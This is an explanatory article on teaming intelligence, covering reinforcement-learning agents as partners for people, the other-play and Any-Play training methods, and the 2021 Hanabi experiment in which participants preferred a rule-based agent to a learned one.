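# Teaming intelligence: reinforcement-learning agents as partners for people in missile defence, surgery and other high-stakes work

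## What teaming intelligence means

Teaming intelligence is the ability of an artificial agent to work well with others, especially people, on a shared task. It differs from being good at the task. A program can play a cooperative card game almost perfectly with a copy of itself and still be a bad partner for a person. The subject draws on both human factors research, which studies how people work with machines in places such as cockpits and control rooms, and reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error. Reinforcement learning produced the programs that beat the best human Go players.

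### Origin of the term

Reinforcement-learning researchers took up the definition of teaming intelligence in *No AI Is an Island* (2019), an article by Matthew Johnson, a robotics researcher and retired naval aviator, and Alonso Vera of NASA's Ames Research Center. The article defines it as the knowledge, skills and strategies for managing interdependence, the ways each party's work depends on the other's. Johnson and Vera compare playing a sheet of music as a solo with playing it as a duet. The notes are the same, but duet players must also know where their parts meet, be able to hear and signal each other, and judge when to wait. Johnson and Vera think most human activities are more like the duet. They also hold, against intuition, that a more capable machine needs more teaming ability, and they point to airliners, whose advanced models typically require longer pilot training than their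 predecessors did.

Johnson and Vera's main cautionary example is the US Navy's littoral combat ship, which its designers automated heavily so that a small crew could sail it. The crew shrank to about 55 sailors, a third of a frigate's. But each crew needed 18 months of training instead of six, only sailors of middle rank and above could do the work, and the ship achieved about a third of a frigate's mission goals. Johnson and Vera blame requirements that did not treat people as part of the system. The case is weaker evidence than it looks, because mission output fell in direct proportion to crew size, as they note, and they had no data on how much effort the designers spent on teaming. The figures do show that automation shifted the work onto fewer and more highly trained people.

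Another of their examples is out of date. In 2019 they contrasted Tesla's driver-assistance system, which keeps the driver involved and was already on sale, with Google's Waymo cars, which carry people only as passengers and were not on sale. Waymo now sells driverless rides in several American cities. Machines can evidently replace people in some tasks, so the argument for teaming has to rest on tasks where machines can't.

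In *The Case for Teamwork* (2019), a letter to the same magazine, Philip Cohen, Barbara Grosz, Candace Sidner and Liz Sonenberg promptly objected that they and many others had made the article's case for three decades, citing formal theories of joint plans and commitments going back to the 1980s. Johnson and Vera agreed that the research was old, but replied that they were addressing the engineers who still built systems without it. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the underlying idea further back, to the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider, who wanted people to think with a computer as they would with a colleague whose abilities complement their own.

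The term "teaming intelligence" entered reinforcement-learning research in 2021, when Siu, Peña and colleagues borrowed it from Johnson and Vera in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*. They argued that the field had understudied teaming because it concentrated on adversarial games, and they found that people disliked a learned partner that scored no worse than a hand-written one. Most of the researchers worked at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre. According to the laboratory's article about the study, they had missile defence and complex surgery in mind, but the experiment tested the agents only in a card game.

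Companies have since begun to call AI agents in offices "teammates". *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) describes one that has its own account in a company's team chats, code repositories and shared documents. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on 240 tasks covering eight dimensions of teamwork, such as refusing an unsafe shortcut and checking a weaker model's work. General capability predicted much of the result, but the teamwork scores of nearly equally capable models differed by up to 11 points. That fits Johnson and Vera's claim that teaming is partly a separate ability, though a good score on such tasks doesn't show that a model would work well with a particular surgeon or radar operator.

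### Teammate, tool and supervised machine

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defines a team as an interdependent group whose members have their own roles and pursue a common goal. This gives two tests of whether a machine is a teammate: whether it has its own role and whether it pursues the common goal. Johnson and Vera add a third test, mutual adjustment, which means that each party must be able to change what it does in response to what the other is doing.

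Interdependence can be a strict requirement, as when one party's output is the other's input, or an opportunity, as when one party notices something and warns the other. In both cases, one party can give help only if the other can take it. *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a 2021 review of definitions and debates, gives the extreme example of a person and a robot pushing a box together, where even synchronising their movements is very hard. A calculator and its user are not interdependent, because the user depends on the calculator but it needs only key presses from the user. The calculator also has no goal to share and never adjusts.

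A supervised machine comes closer to being a teammate. In a factory cell, for example, an operator may watch a welding robot and have a button to stop it. The two depend on each other, since the robot does the welding and the operator steps in when something jams, and both serve the same production target. But only the operator adjusts. The robot welds the same way whether the operator is alert, busy or confused, so it is not a teammate in the sense used here.

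To make its planning software for the Mars Exploration Rovers work well with engineers, NASA had to change the algorithm as well as the interface. In 2002 its Ames centre fielded a scheduler into which mission engineers entered some 500 to 700 activities, with about as many constraints, before pressing a button marked "Plan All". The resulting plan was optimal on paper, but it rearranged the engineers' work so thoroughly that they could hardly check or modify it, and they nicknamed the system "the blender". The engineers asked for a way to pin activities in place, and the developers added one, but according to Johnson and Vera this did not fix the underlying problem. The developers eventually solved it with a new algorithm that disturbed the engineers' placements as little as possible while still optimising the whole plan. Later Mars missions and the International Space Station used the system.

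Johnson and Vera condense the skills of a teammate into three properties, which they take from earlier research on automation:

- Observability: others can see the relevant parts of the agent's state and of what it knows about the task, the team and the surroundings.
- Predictability: others can foresee the agent's actions well enough to rely on them when they plan their own.
- Directability: others can influence what the agent does, by command, by suggestion or by supplying a telling piece of information.

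Each property applies to the person as well as the agent. An agent that its partner can observe also needs sensors and software to observe that partner, and Johnson and Vera judged in 2019 that few systems had any awareness of the people they worked with. Even a robot vacuum cleaner can have a little of all three properties on the machine's side. A later Roomba shows its owner a map of what it has cleaned, displays how long a job will take and lets the owner schedule the next one.

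### The dispute over the word "teammate"

Many researchers reject the word for a machine. In *Human-Centered AI*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman wants designers to begin with people in charge of technology and calls it dangerous to begin with machine autonomy. Shneiderman counts fatal accidents with self-driving cars and deadly failures of autonomous missile systems in the second Iraq War among the consequences of autonomy-first design. The missile failures fall within one of the domains that Lincoln Laboratory named. On this view, a word that suggests a peer encourages people to give up control they should keep. Sarkar (2023) argues that the related word "collaboration" is misleading and takes credit away from the people whose labour stands behind an AI system, many of them in the Global South. Sarkar prefers "tool" or "instrument".

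Defenders of the word "teammate" answer that it implies less than its critics think. The National Academies committee says that it implies neither humanness nor equal standing, and cites teams of people and animals, because a dog can be an excellent partner without being anything like a person. Nor does the word imply a loss of human control, because who commands whom is a separate question from who belongs to the team. The committee advises against giving AI systems human-like features. In *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), an exchange on a professional forum, Nancy Cooke of Arizona State University similarly proposed thinking of machine teammates as another species. Some definitions are stricter. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* reserves "teaming" for the most interdependent kind of collaboration with social bonding added, which would exclude most agents built so far. By contrast,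 *Humans and cyber-physical systems as teammates?*, which deals with manufacturing, drops mutual trust and benevolence from the list of requirements because they do not apply to factory work.

Some evidence on how the label "teammate" affects people comes from *What's in a Name?* (2026), which combines a survey of 751 employees who use AI at least weekly with two experiments based on written scenarios. Employees who saw their AI system as a teammate were more accepting of it. But when the researchers introduced an AI system as a teammate in the experiments, the label was associated with lower scores on some measures of acceptance, after they controlled for how much of a mind participants attributed to the system. Participants did not work with the system described, so this result applies only to first impressions.

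The defenders seem right about the research concept, because interdependence, a shared goal and mutual adjustment do not require a machine to have a mind or take command away from a person. But this does not answer Sarkar's point about labour, and users who hear "teammate" may not understand it as the committee defines it. Bruni and colleagues, who build such systems, find the debate "quite sterile" and propose "sidekick" instead, though the technical problem is the same under any of these names.

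### Reinforcement learning and the score of a team

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes part of its situation, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. It tries actions over many rounds without being told which is right, and the training method shifts it towards those that brought the most reward. The rule it uses to choose an action in each situation is its policy. A rule-based agent also has a policy, but a programmer wrote it by hand.

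What the training method tries to raise is the return, the total reward over a whole game or mission. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the return is

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Chance plays a part in most tasks, so the quantity of interest is the expected return, the average over many games. In a fully cooperative task both partners receive the same reward, and the team therefore has a single score. Write J(A, B) for the expected return when policy A fills one seat and policy B the other.

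The usual way to train such a team is self-play, in which the agent practises with copies of itself. Self-play trains a policy A to maximise J(A, A). An agent that works with people needs a high J(A, H), where H is a person's policy. Nobody can write H down, and it differs between people and changes as a person gains experience.

The gap hardly matters in chess or Go. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play that converges reaches an equilibrium, and an equilibrium policy achieves at least its guaranteed value against any opponent. Cooperation offers no such guarantee, because a partner who acts in ways the agent doesn't expect can lower the score of both. Cooperative tasks also tend to have many equally good solutions that fail when partners combine them. For example, driving on either side of the road works if everyone uses the same side. A convention is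 a shared way of acting or signalling that works only if both partners follow it. Two copies of one agent can settle on any convention, however odd, because no outsider has to understand it.

Researchers therefore distinguish an agent's score in self-play, where it plays with a copy of itself, from its score in cross-play, where it plays with partners it did not meet in training. Cross-play with a person is called human-play. The hardest version of cross-play is zero-shot coordination, in which the partners must succeed at their first encounter. Siu and colleagues collected published results for Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. A learned agent called ACHA averaged 22.7 points in self-play and 1.0 in cross-play. Another, SAD+AUX, averaged 24.0 in self-play, 21.1 with unfamiliar machine partners and 9.2 with people. The original experiments used different conditions,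 so small differences between agents mean little, but those conditions are unlikely to explain a drop from 21 points to 9. The drop suggests that an agent can play well with unfamiliar machines and still play poorly with people.

### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reduces the difficulty to a one-move game. Two players who cannot communicate each choose one of ten levers. Both receive the lever's payoff if they choose the same one, and nothing otherwise. When all ten levers pay 1 and look alike, strangers can only guess, so they match one time in ten and their expected score is 0.1.

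Now let one lever pay 0.9 while the other nine still pay 1. An agent in self-play soon settles on one of the nine, say the fourth, because J(A, A) is then 1, the highest score available. A second agent, trained separately, also settles on one of the nine, but nothing makes it the fourth. The two match one time in nine, so

J(A, B) = 1/9 × 1 ≈ 0.11.

Each agent looked perfect during training. They would have scored 0.9 every time if both had chosen the odd lever, but it is the only one that self-play never selects. Making one lever slightly worse raises the score two strangers can achieve from 0.1 to 0.9, because it gives them a lever they can agree on.

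Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, changes what the agent practises against. The nine equal levers are symmetrical, which means that one could shuffle their labels without changing the game. During training, other-play pairs the agent with a copy of itself whose labels have undergone a random shuffle of this kind. A private agreement on "the fourth lever" is then worthless, since the partner's fourth lever may be anybody's seventh. The arithmetic is short. Suppose the policy picks the odd lever with probability p and one of the nine otherwise. Both players pick the odd lever with probability p². Both pick from the nine with probability (1 − p)², and after the shuffle they match in only a ninth of those cases. The expected score is

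0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9.

This is 0.11 at p = 0 and reaches its maximum of 0.9 at p = 1, so the agent learns to pull the odd lever. In the experiment, agents trained with other-play earned 0.9 both in training and with separately trained partners, while self-play agents earned 1.0 in training but failed to coordinate with separately trained partners.

A person may not reason this way, though. Other-play assumes that the partner was also built for meeting strangers and that neither side can use the labels, but people often use labels. When people are asked where they would look for a friend lost in New York, they converge on certain places without any discussion. Game theorists call these places focal points. Suppose the levers stand in a row and a certain person pulls the leftmost, worth 1, half the time and the odd one, worth 0.9, three times in ten. With this person, an agent that pulls the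 leftmost lever earns 0.5 on average, and an agent that pulls the odd lever earns 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The right choice depends on H. Hu and colleagues observe that if one could predict accurately what people will do, coordinating with them would reduce to learning a best response to those predictions. The main difficulty, for a task of any complexity, is making those predictions.

### Trust, legibility and predictability

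A good J(A, H) is not enough if the person refuses to work with the agent, or follows it into an error. Human factors researchers study this problem under the heading of trust. Siu and colleagues adopt John Lee and Katrina See's definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. A person's trust in an agent should match the agent's capability, which is called trust calibration. A related idea, trust resolution, concerns whether the person trusts the agent in the right situations. Suppose an agent is right in 99% of routine cases and 50% of rare ones. An operator who relies on it equally in both may judge its average performance accurately and still make a serious mistake by following it in a rare case.

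In a 1997 paper on automation, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley gave the ways this goes wrong their standard names. Misuse is relying on a machine more than it deserves. Disuse is neglecting or switching off a machine that would have helped. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without regard for how this affects the people around it. Johnson and Vera think that people tend towards blind trust or open contempt because machines give them so little information to judge by. They use the term "invisible incompetence" for a system's failure to show that it has reached the limit of what it can do, as when pilots did not know where their autopilot's competence ended. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on decision support, describes a "fluency trap", in which a system's polished manner raises people's trust in it without improving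 their decisions.

Two properties of an agent's behaviour help a person to calibrate. An agent is legible if its actions reveal what it intends, and predictable if its actions match what its partner expects. Anca Dragan and colleagues, whose work on robot motion Siu and colleagues draw on, showed that the two can conflict. For example, a robot arm might reach for one of two cups that stand close together. If the onlooker already knows which cup is the target, the straight path is the predictable one. If the onlooker does not know, a path that swings wide to one side reveals the target sooner, so it is more legible but less predictable. Dragan and colleagues give legibility priority in close collaboration. Self-play rewards neither property, because a copy of the agent already shares its conventions.

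### What makes a task high-stakes

Missile defence and surgery differ from the games in which researchers test most learned partners. Errors are serious and often irreversible, and a person who finds an action puzzling has no time to ask about it. The users are also experts. Hosea Siu said in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's article that a guidance assistant for missile defence would go to people on ships "who have been doing this for 25 years". They will compare its behaviour with their own settled habits.

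The remaining feature affects the method most directly. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by making mistakes and adjusting to the reward that follows, but in these domains nobody can let it make those mistakes on live missiles or patients, so it has to learn in simulation. A simulator can supply the physics of a missile's flight or, with more difficulty, of soft tissue. It must also supply the partner, so someone has to substitute a stand-in for H in J(A, H). The agent will learn to work with that stand-in, whether or not it resembles the officer or surgeon who later works with the agent.

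## The 2021 Hanabi experiment: equal scores, but people preferred the rule-based partner

Siu and colleagues tested whether a learned agent that had trained with copies of itself, by the other-play method, was prepared well enough to play with people. The agent had never trained with a person or a model of one. They compared it with a hand-written agent in Hanabi.

### The rules of two-player Hanabi

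Hanabi is a game for two to five players. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and a single 5. The players try to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. The score is the sum of the top cards, so a perfect game is worth 25. In the two-player version each player holds five cards facing outwards and therefore sees their partner's hand but not their own. On each turn a player does one of the following:

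- Play a card. If it is the next card in its colour, it joins the stack. If not, the team loses both the card and one of its three lives.
- Discard a card, which earns the team a hint token.
- Give a hint, which costs one of the team's eight hint tokens. The player names a colour or a number and points out every card in the partner's hand that matches.

After playing or discarding a card, the player draws a replacement. The game ends when the team completes all five stacks, when it loses its third life, or when each player has taken one last turn after the deck runs out. Under the published rules, a team that loses all its lives scores zero. Hu and colleagues let such a team keep its points, and Siu and colleagues mention no penalty in their description of the rules.

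Hints are too scarce for players to simply tell each other what they hold. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, calculated that a team can give at most 29 in a game. Half of the 50 cards belong on the stacks, which leaves 25 that the team could discard. But when the deck runs out, the two players still hold ten cards and can play only one more each, so at least eight of those 25 stay in their hands. That leaves 17 discards. The team starts with eight hint tokens and earns one for each discard and for each of the first four stacks it completes, so the total is 8 + 17 + 4 = 29. Giving the colour and number of 25 cards would take 50 hints if each hint covered one card. A hint can cover several, but 29 are still too few.

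Players therefore have to infer more from a hint than its literal content, by asking why their partner chose to give it. Bard and colleagues observe that even beginners do this in their first game, and confidently play cards they only partly know. Hanabi tests teamwork because a player who reasons perfectly about the cards but misreads the partner will still lose lives.

### A hint that depends on a convention

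Suppose Ana and Ben have just begun a game. The only card on the table is a red 1, nobody has discarded anything, and Ben sees no red cards in Ana's hand. Ana points to Ben's newest card and tells him it is red.

Ten cards in the deck are red and one is on the table, so Ben's card is one of the other nine: two 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and the 5. Only a red 2 can go on the stack. Taken literally, the hint gives Ben a two-in-nine chance (about 22%) of a successful play, so he would be reckless to try.

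Many human players would play the card at once. The main rule in *Tips hanabi*, a guide on the online games site Board Game Arena, is that a hint means either "play later", because the card needs saving, or "play now". The receiver should first check whether the card needs saving. Ben's newest card doesn't, because players discard their oldest unmarked card first. Ana's hint must therefore mean "play now", so the card must be the red 2.

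The inference works only if Ana follows the same convention. If she uses colour hints to mark cards worth keeping, Ben's card may well be a red 4, and the team will lose a life if he plays it. The rules don't favour either reading. Board Game Arena warns its users that games go badly when partners interpret hints very differently.

*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) measured how much people's success depends on information of this kind. For every card someone played, it calculated the chance of failure from the literal content of the hints and the visible cards, much as in the sum above, and compared that with the result. In 425 games between people on the site hanab.live, the literal calculation predicted that 31% of plays would fail, but only 5% did. The site's community publishes a system of conventions, so casual players probably gain less. In older games between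 people and three rule-based agents, the calculation predicted that 39% of plays would fail, and 23% did.

The contrast is greatest for cards that no hint had pointed to. People who played such a card with a human partner failed 22% of the time, well below the literal prediction of 69%. With a machine partner, they failed 84% of the time, above the predicted 72%. Players may have read signals into the agents' behaviour that weren't there, though game records can't show what a player was thinking.

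### SmartBot

SmartBot, by Arthur O'Dwyer, was the highest-scoring rule-based agent of its day in two-player self-play, averaging 23.0 points. It tracks what both players publicly know about every card. This lets it identify cards in its own hand that are safe to play, even when its partner doesn't realise it can. It prioritises those cards, which saves the partner a hint. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up study, describes SmartBot as using common human conventions.

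Under O'Dwyer's rules, SmartBot interprets every move as if its partner were another SmartBot. Bard and colleagues point out that with a different partner, SmartBot's record can become so wrong that it rules out every possible value for one of its own cards. Siu and colleagues found no earlier test of SmartBot with people, or with any agent other than itself.

### Other-Play

Other-Play is the agent that Hu and colleagues trained with the method of the same name. Where self-play looks for the policy with the highest J(A, A), other-play looks for

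A* = arg max over A of E[ J(A, φ(A)) ], with φ drawn at random from Φ.

Here Φ is the set of the game's symmetries, φ(A) is the policy A relabelled by one of them, and E is the average over all of them. In the lever game, this objective selects the one lever worth 0.9, because no relabelling can swap it with another.

In Hanabi the symmetries are the colours. Swapping red and blue throughout doesn't change the game, but swapping 1s and 4s would, because the stacks have to run in order. The five colours can be rearranged in 120 ways. In each training game, each of the two copies gets its own random rearrangement of the colours, so one copy's red may be the other's blue.

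This removes codes that attach a meaning to one particular colour. Hu and colleagues found a self-play agent that hinted a certain colour to make its partner discard its first card, while another agent, trained separately by the same method, took the same hint as a signal to play its second card. Under random rearrangement the partner ties such a code to a different colour four times in five, so the code stops paying. A convention that treats all colours alike is unaffected. "A colour hint means keep this card" survives, which is useful, but so does an arbitrary rule such as "any colour hint means play your fifth card". Hu and colleagues found exactly that rule in one of their other-play agents. (Siu and colleagues cite the case too, but describe the signal as one to discard the fifth card.)

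Hu and colleagues also proved that if one designer uses other-play, the partner's designer can do no better than to use it too. The proof depends on labels being meaningless, so its guarantee doesn't extend to a partner who learned the game by playing casually with other people.

The evidence for the agent was nevertheless good in 2021. Siu and colleagues used a version trained with other-play and an extra task, predicting whether each of its cards was playable, discardable or unknown. Paired with separately trained agents of the same type, it averaged 22.5 points, the best cross-play result then published. Other-play accounts for only part of that score, because agents trained with the extra task alone had already reached 21.1. This was also a rather weak test of play with strangers, because the partners were trained by the same method and differed only in their random starting points and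 the details of their neural networks.

Hu and colleagues had also tested the Other-Play agent with 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with it and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.8 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent, compared with 9.2 points and 85% of games with the self-play agent. The researchers recorded only scores, so the test could not show whether anyone had liked playing with either agent.

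### How the experiment worked

Siu and colleagues recruited 29 adults, who took part by video call in sessions of roughly two hours. After a practice game, each participant played three games with one agent and then three with the other. The experiment was single-blind, so participants knew the agents only as the first and the second. The researchers counterbalanced the order so that improvement with practice would not favour either agent.

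After every game, participants rated twelve statements on a seven-point scale, including "I understand the agent's intentions" and "I do not trust the agent". After both blocks, they answered eight questions that compared the agents directly, such as which one they preferred. Everyone received a $10 gift card, and the highest scorer received another $50, which gave participants some incentive to score well.

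The researchers expected Other-Play to score higher and to be the more popular partner. Ross Allen, one of the researchers, explained why in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's article. If agents that had never played together could play well with each other, people who knew the game should play well with them too, and people generally like a partner they do well with.

### Scores and ratings

The agents' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), meaning that chance alone would often produce a gap as large as the observed one. But results varied so much from person to person that the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. One participant scored 57 points more over three games with SmartBot than with Other-Play. The four participants with the next largest gaps each scored at least 28 points more with Other-Play.

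The direct comparisons were much less ambiguous. On seven of the eight questions participants favoured SmartBot by a statistically significant margin. They preferred playing with it, trusted it more and found it more reliable. They felt that they understood it better and that it understood them better, and they even judged it the better Hanabi player. (The laboratory's article goes further and says that all 29 preferred SmartBot, but the paper reports a significant preference, not a unanimous one.)

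On the eighth question, participants were split over which agent caused more mental workload. Some found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up on working with it. One complained, after several wasted hints, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

The ratings after each game were more mixed. Neither the type of agent nor the participant's experience made a significant difference to ratings of trust, whether the agent was contributing, or whether the game had gone well. Other ratings did differ, but mostly among experienced players. So the preference for SmartBot was clearest when participants had to choose between the two agents, and a study that asked only about trust after each game might have missed it.

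Participants' ratings of how well the team was playing correlated only weakly with the score (r about 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match), and their ratings of how well the agent was playing did not correlate with it significantly. The mismatch between score and preference was clearest for three people who reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, one of them twice. Over three games with each agent, they scored 57 points with Other-Play and 28 with SmartBot, 68 and 48, and 70 and 35, yet all three gave SmartBot the strongest preference the scale allowed.

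I think the safest reading is that a good score did not persuade these three people to prefer a partner, and that the experiment can't show whether it should have. They rejected the partner with whom they did better, which looks like disuse if trust should match capability. But three games are a small sample, and the researchers did not control the order of the cards, which can make a good score easy or impossible. A player may also reasonably dislike a partner who scores well for reasons they can't follow, because they can't tell when the good scores will stop.

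### The experts' verdict

Participants rated their experience with Hanabi on the same seven-point scale. Siu and colleagues counted the 19 who chose 6 or 7 as experts and the other ten as novices. The two groups' ratings of SmartBot did not differ significantly. But the experts rated Other-Play far more harshly than the novices did on five statements about teamwork, comfort, how well the team was playing, and how well person and agent understood each other. On four of the five, the groups differed by more than one standard deviation, a very large effect for a survey.

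People's preference for the rule-based partner is less certain than the statistics suggest. The comparison treated each of the 87 games as a separate observation, but every participant played three of them, and three ratings from the same person are not independent. Even so, the difference is large enough to be hard to dismiss.

Siu and colleagues base their main argument about real use on this result. The first users are likely to be experts, like the ships' crews in Hosea Siu's example, so their opinion will largely decide whether anyone adopts a learned agent. If experts turn against such an agent in a card game, experts in operations are likely to do the same. According to the laboratory's article, the self-described experts also gave up on the agent more often.

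The argument is plausible, but it rests on two assumptions that the experiment did not test. The first is that professionals would react to an agent as Hanabi players did. A ship's crew trains together under common procedures and could spend months learning how a particular agent behaves, whereas the participants had three games. Professionals might be more tolerant than the players because they have time to adjust, or less tolerant because errors in their work are more serious than losing a life token. The second assumption is that people won't use a system they dislike. An officer may have orders to use it regardless of preference, but could still ignore its advice.

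### Why people disliked Other-Play

Siu and colleagues offer several explanations, none of which the experiment tested directly. One is that other-play assumes a partner built to play with strangers, whereas human players commonly agree on conventions before a game and discuss the game afterwards. This difference can't explain the preference by itself, because SmartBot's rules make the even narrower assumption that the partner is another SmartBot. How closely the assumed partner resembles a person probably matters more. A second SmartBot would use conventions that people already know, whereas a relabelled copy of Other-Play would use whatever happened to score well in training.

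The next explanation is that Other-Play's moves are hard to read. Hu and colleagues, who played with a closely related agent, report that it tended to use colour hints either to mark a card for keeping or to prepare for a second hint that gave the number. They found this easy to understand, though untypical of seasoned players. If an agent with that habit had taken Ana's place in the example with Ben, the team would have lost a life, and Ben would have been more likely to make the mistake the more firmly he held the human convention. This would also explain the experts' harsher ratings.

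Rule-based agents can have this fault too. Of the three in Fukushima and colleagues' data, two choose hints to prompt a particular action by the person. The third, Outer, gives informative hints but does not choose them for this purpose. Judging by the literal odds, people took similar risks with all three, but 34% of their plays failed with Outer, compared with 14% and 18% with the other two. The gap between prediction and outcome differed in the same direction when the researchers compared games by the same person. So it seems to matter a good deal whether an agent's hints fit the way people read them.

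Alternatively, some of Other-Play's moves may simply have been bad, as participants told the researchers. One called the rule-based agent dumb but workable, and said that the learned one knew the rules but did not move like part of a team. Siu and colleagues suggest adding a filter to stop learned agents from making "obvious" mistakes. The laboratory's researchers forecast that people would come to trust the same agent if it could explain its moves. That makes sense if the moves were good but obscure, but explaining a bad move would probably not help.

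The last explanation concerns experts. In the psychologist Gary Klein's model of recognition-primed decisions, experienced people under uncertainty recognise a situation as a familiar type, which tells them most of what to do without weighing every option. A partner whose moves fit no familiar type makes that knowledge useless, which hurts experts more than novices. Siu and colleagues point out that experience correlated significantly with score in games with SmartBot (0.25) but not in games with Other-Play (0.19). This is weak evidence, because a difference that small could easily be chance.

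The expert ratings fit Klein's model, but they could also be explained by experts just being better at spotting errors. Teaching experts the agent's conventions before they play could help distinguish the two explanations. Their ratings should then recover if the problem was unfamiliar patterns, but not if it was errors.

### How far the result reaches

The experiment's most serious limit is that it tested only one agent of each kind. SmartBot's rules were written and Other-Play's behaviour was learned, but the two also differ in many other ways, any of which could explain the preference. The experiment therefore shows only that people preferred this rule-based agent to this learned one.

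A later study with different agents had a similar result. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) had 94 students play two games each with another person, a rule-based agent called Piers and a learned agent called Rainbow. The students then rated how cooperative each partner had been, from 1 to 6. Human partners averaged 4.1, Piers 3.7 and Rainbow 2.4. The students learned whether a partner was human after the games but before the ratings, which may have affected the small difference between people and Piers but can't explain the much larger one between the two agents.

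However, Rainbow was a weaker candidate than Other-Play. It had learned Hanabi by playing only with Piers, and agents trained with a single partner usually make more mistakes with anyone else. The students may have rated Rainbow lower because it played poorly. That explanation is less likely for the 2021 experiment, where the scores were similar.

The 2021 sample was also small and skewed towards experienced players, and participants rated their own experience level. Hanabi is an extreme case because partners depend on each other at every turn and can't talk, so a misread signal does immediate damage and nobody can ask what it meant. Siu and colleagues caution against generalising to games without these properties, though they note that people who played the video game Dota 2 alongside OpenAI's learned agents similarly complained about styles of play they could not at first understand.

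In a larger follow-up in 2025, Siu and colleagues found that some learned agents received higher teamwork ratings than the rule-based ones, so the 2021 experiment should not be taken to show that people will always prefer rule-based partners.

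## Predicting which agents people will like: Any-Play and the 2025 Hanabi study

Reinforcement learning needs far too many games for people to rate an agent while it is still learning, so developers can't use such ratings to spot a bad partner early. Lucas and Allen (2022), in *Any-Play*, trained each of their Hanabi agents on 500,000 batches of 128 games, or 64 million games, some of them reused. At five minutes a game, even ten million games would occupy more than 400 people full-time for a year. Ross Allen, who also worked on the 2021 experiment, said in a second article from MIT Lincoln Laboratory that the feedback would take "millions of hours and personalities".

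Developers therefore want a measure, computed from games between machines, that predicts how people will judge an agent. They could use it to choose among finished agents or add it to the reward during training.

### Cross-play within and between algorithms

The usual candidate is cross-play. Hu and colleagues, who developed Other-Play, called it a "cheap proxy" for a training method's potential with human partners. But researchers usually pair only agents trained by the same method, as in the tests of Other-Play. Lucas and Allen object that such partners are close relatives, and distinguish two scores for a training method α:

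within(α) = average of J(A, A′), where α produced both A and A′ in separate runs

between(α) = average of J(A, B), where α produced A and some other method produced B

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, found that Other-Play agents consistently came to use number hints as the signal to play a card. These agents averaged 22.8 points when paired with each other. They averaged only 4.1 with an agent that was also a strong player but had received extra reward for colour hints early in its training and did not share this habit.

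Another possible weakness of cross-play within one algorithm is that the agents usually come from the same code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* by training 176 Other-Play agents to play the cooperative game Yokai, using 22 variants of the code. Half of the variants played too poorly to compare. Agents from the other 11 averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same variant and 4.85 with partners from a different one. This suggests that small programming choices matter little, at least in this game. But every partner was still an Other-Play agent, so the result doesn't answer Lucas and Allen's objection.

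In the 2021 experiment, people disliked an agent that scored very well with partners trained by the same algorithm. Lucas and Allen took this as evidence that such scores are a poor guide to how an agent will do with people. According to the laboratory's article, the researchers regarded cross-play between algorithms as the best available predictor. The article also calls the link between cross-play and human preference "still a hypothesis". Lucas and Allen did not test the link with people, and they end their paper by asking whether it holds.

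### How Any-Play works

Any-Play is Lucas and Allen's method for raising the score between algorithms. It trains two agents together, a "specialiser" that learns to play in many different styles and an "accommodator" that learns to cope with them. Each training game runs as follows:

1. The program draws a number z at random, for example from 1 to 16. Each number will come to stand for a style of play.
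2. The specialiser receives the number, but the accommodator doesn't.
3. As they play, the accommodator estimates from what it has observed how probable each of the 16 numbers is.
4. Both agents receive the same reward, which combines the points from the game with a term for how well the accommodator identified z.

The reward at each step is

R = R_game + λ log q(z),

where q(z) is the probability that the accommodator gave to the true number. If it was certain and right, the second term is zero. If it guessed blindly among 16 numbers, log q(z) is about −2.8. The factor λ sets how much this counts against the points. Lucas and Allen raised it if the accommodator wasn't learning to identify the styles and lowered it if the game score wasn't improving.

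No one specifies what style 7 should look like. The shared reward is higher if style 7 differs recognisably from the other 15 and if it wins points, so training tends to produce styles that are distinct and reasonably good. The accommodator has to respond well to all of them. After training, only the accommodator goes on to play with unfamiliar partners.

A small game from Hu and colleagues' 2021 paper shows the intended effect. Alice sees a cat or a dog, which Bob can't see. She can send Bob one of two signals without losing points, leave the game with 1 point, or give up 5 points to lift a barrier so that Bob sees the animal. Bob can then leave with half a point or guess the animal. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. In self-play, Alice and Bob settle on a code for the signals and earn 10 every time. But half of separately trained agents settle on the opposite code,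 so pairs of strangers earn 10 or lose 10 and average zero. If Alice lifts the barrier instead, she and any sensible partner earn 10 − 5 = 5.

With four styles, every pairing of ten separately trained Any-Play agents found this solution. With two, three, five or six styles, some pairings still failed. Lucas and Allen attribute this to Alice having exactly four possible moves. With four styles, training ties each move to one style. No move is then free to signal an animal, so Bob learns to trust only what he sees behind the barrier. Matching styles to moves this precisely would be hard in a larger game, but the number of styles mattered less in Hanabi, where anything from 8 to 64 gave good results.

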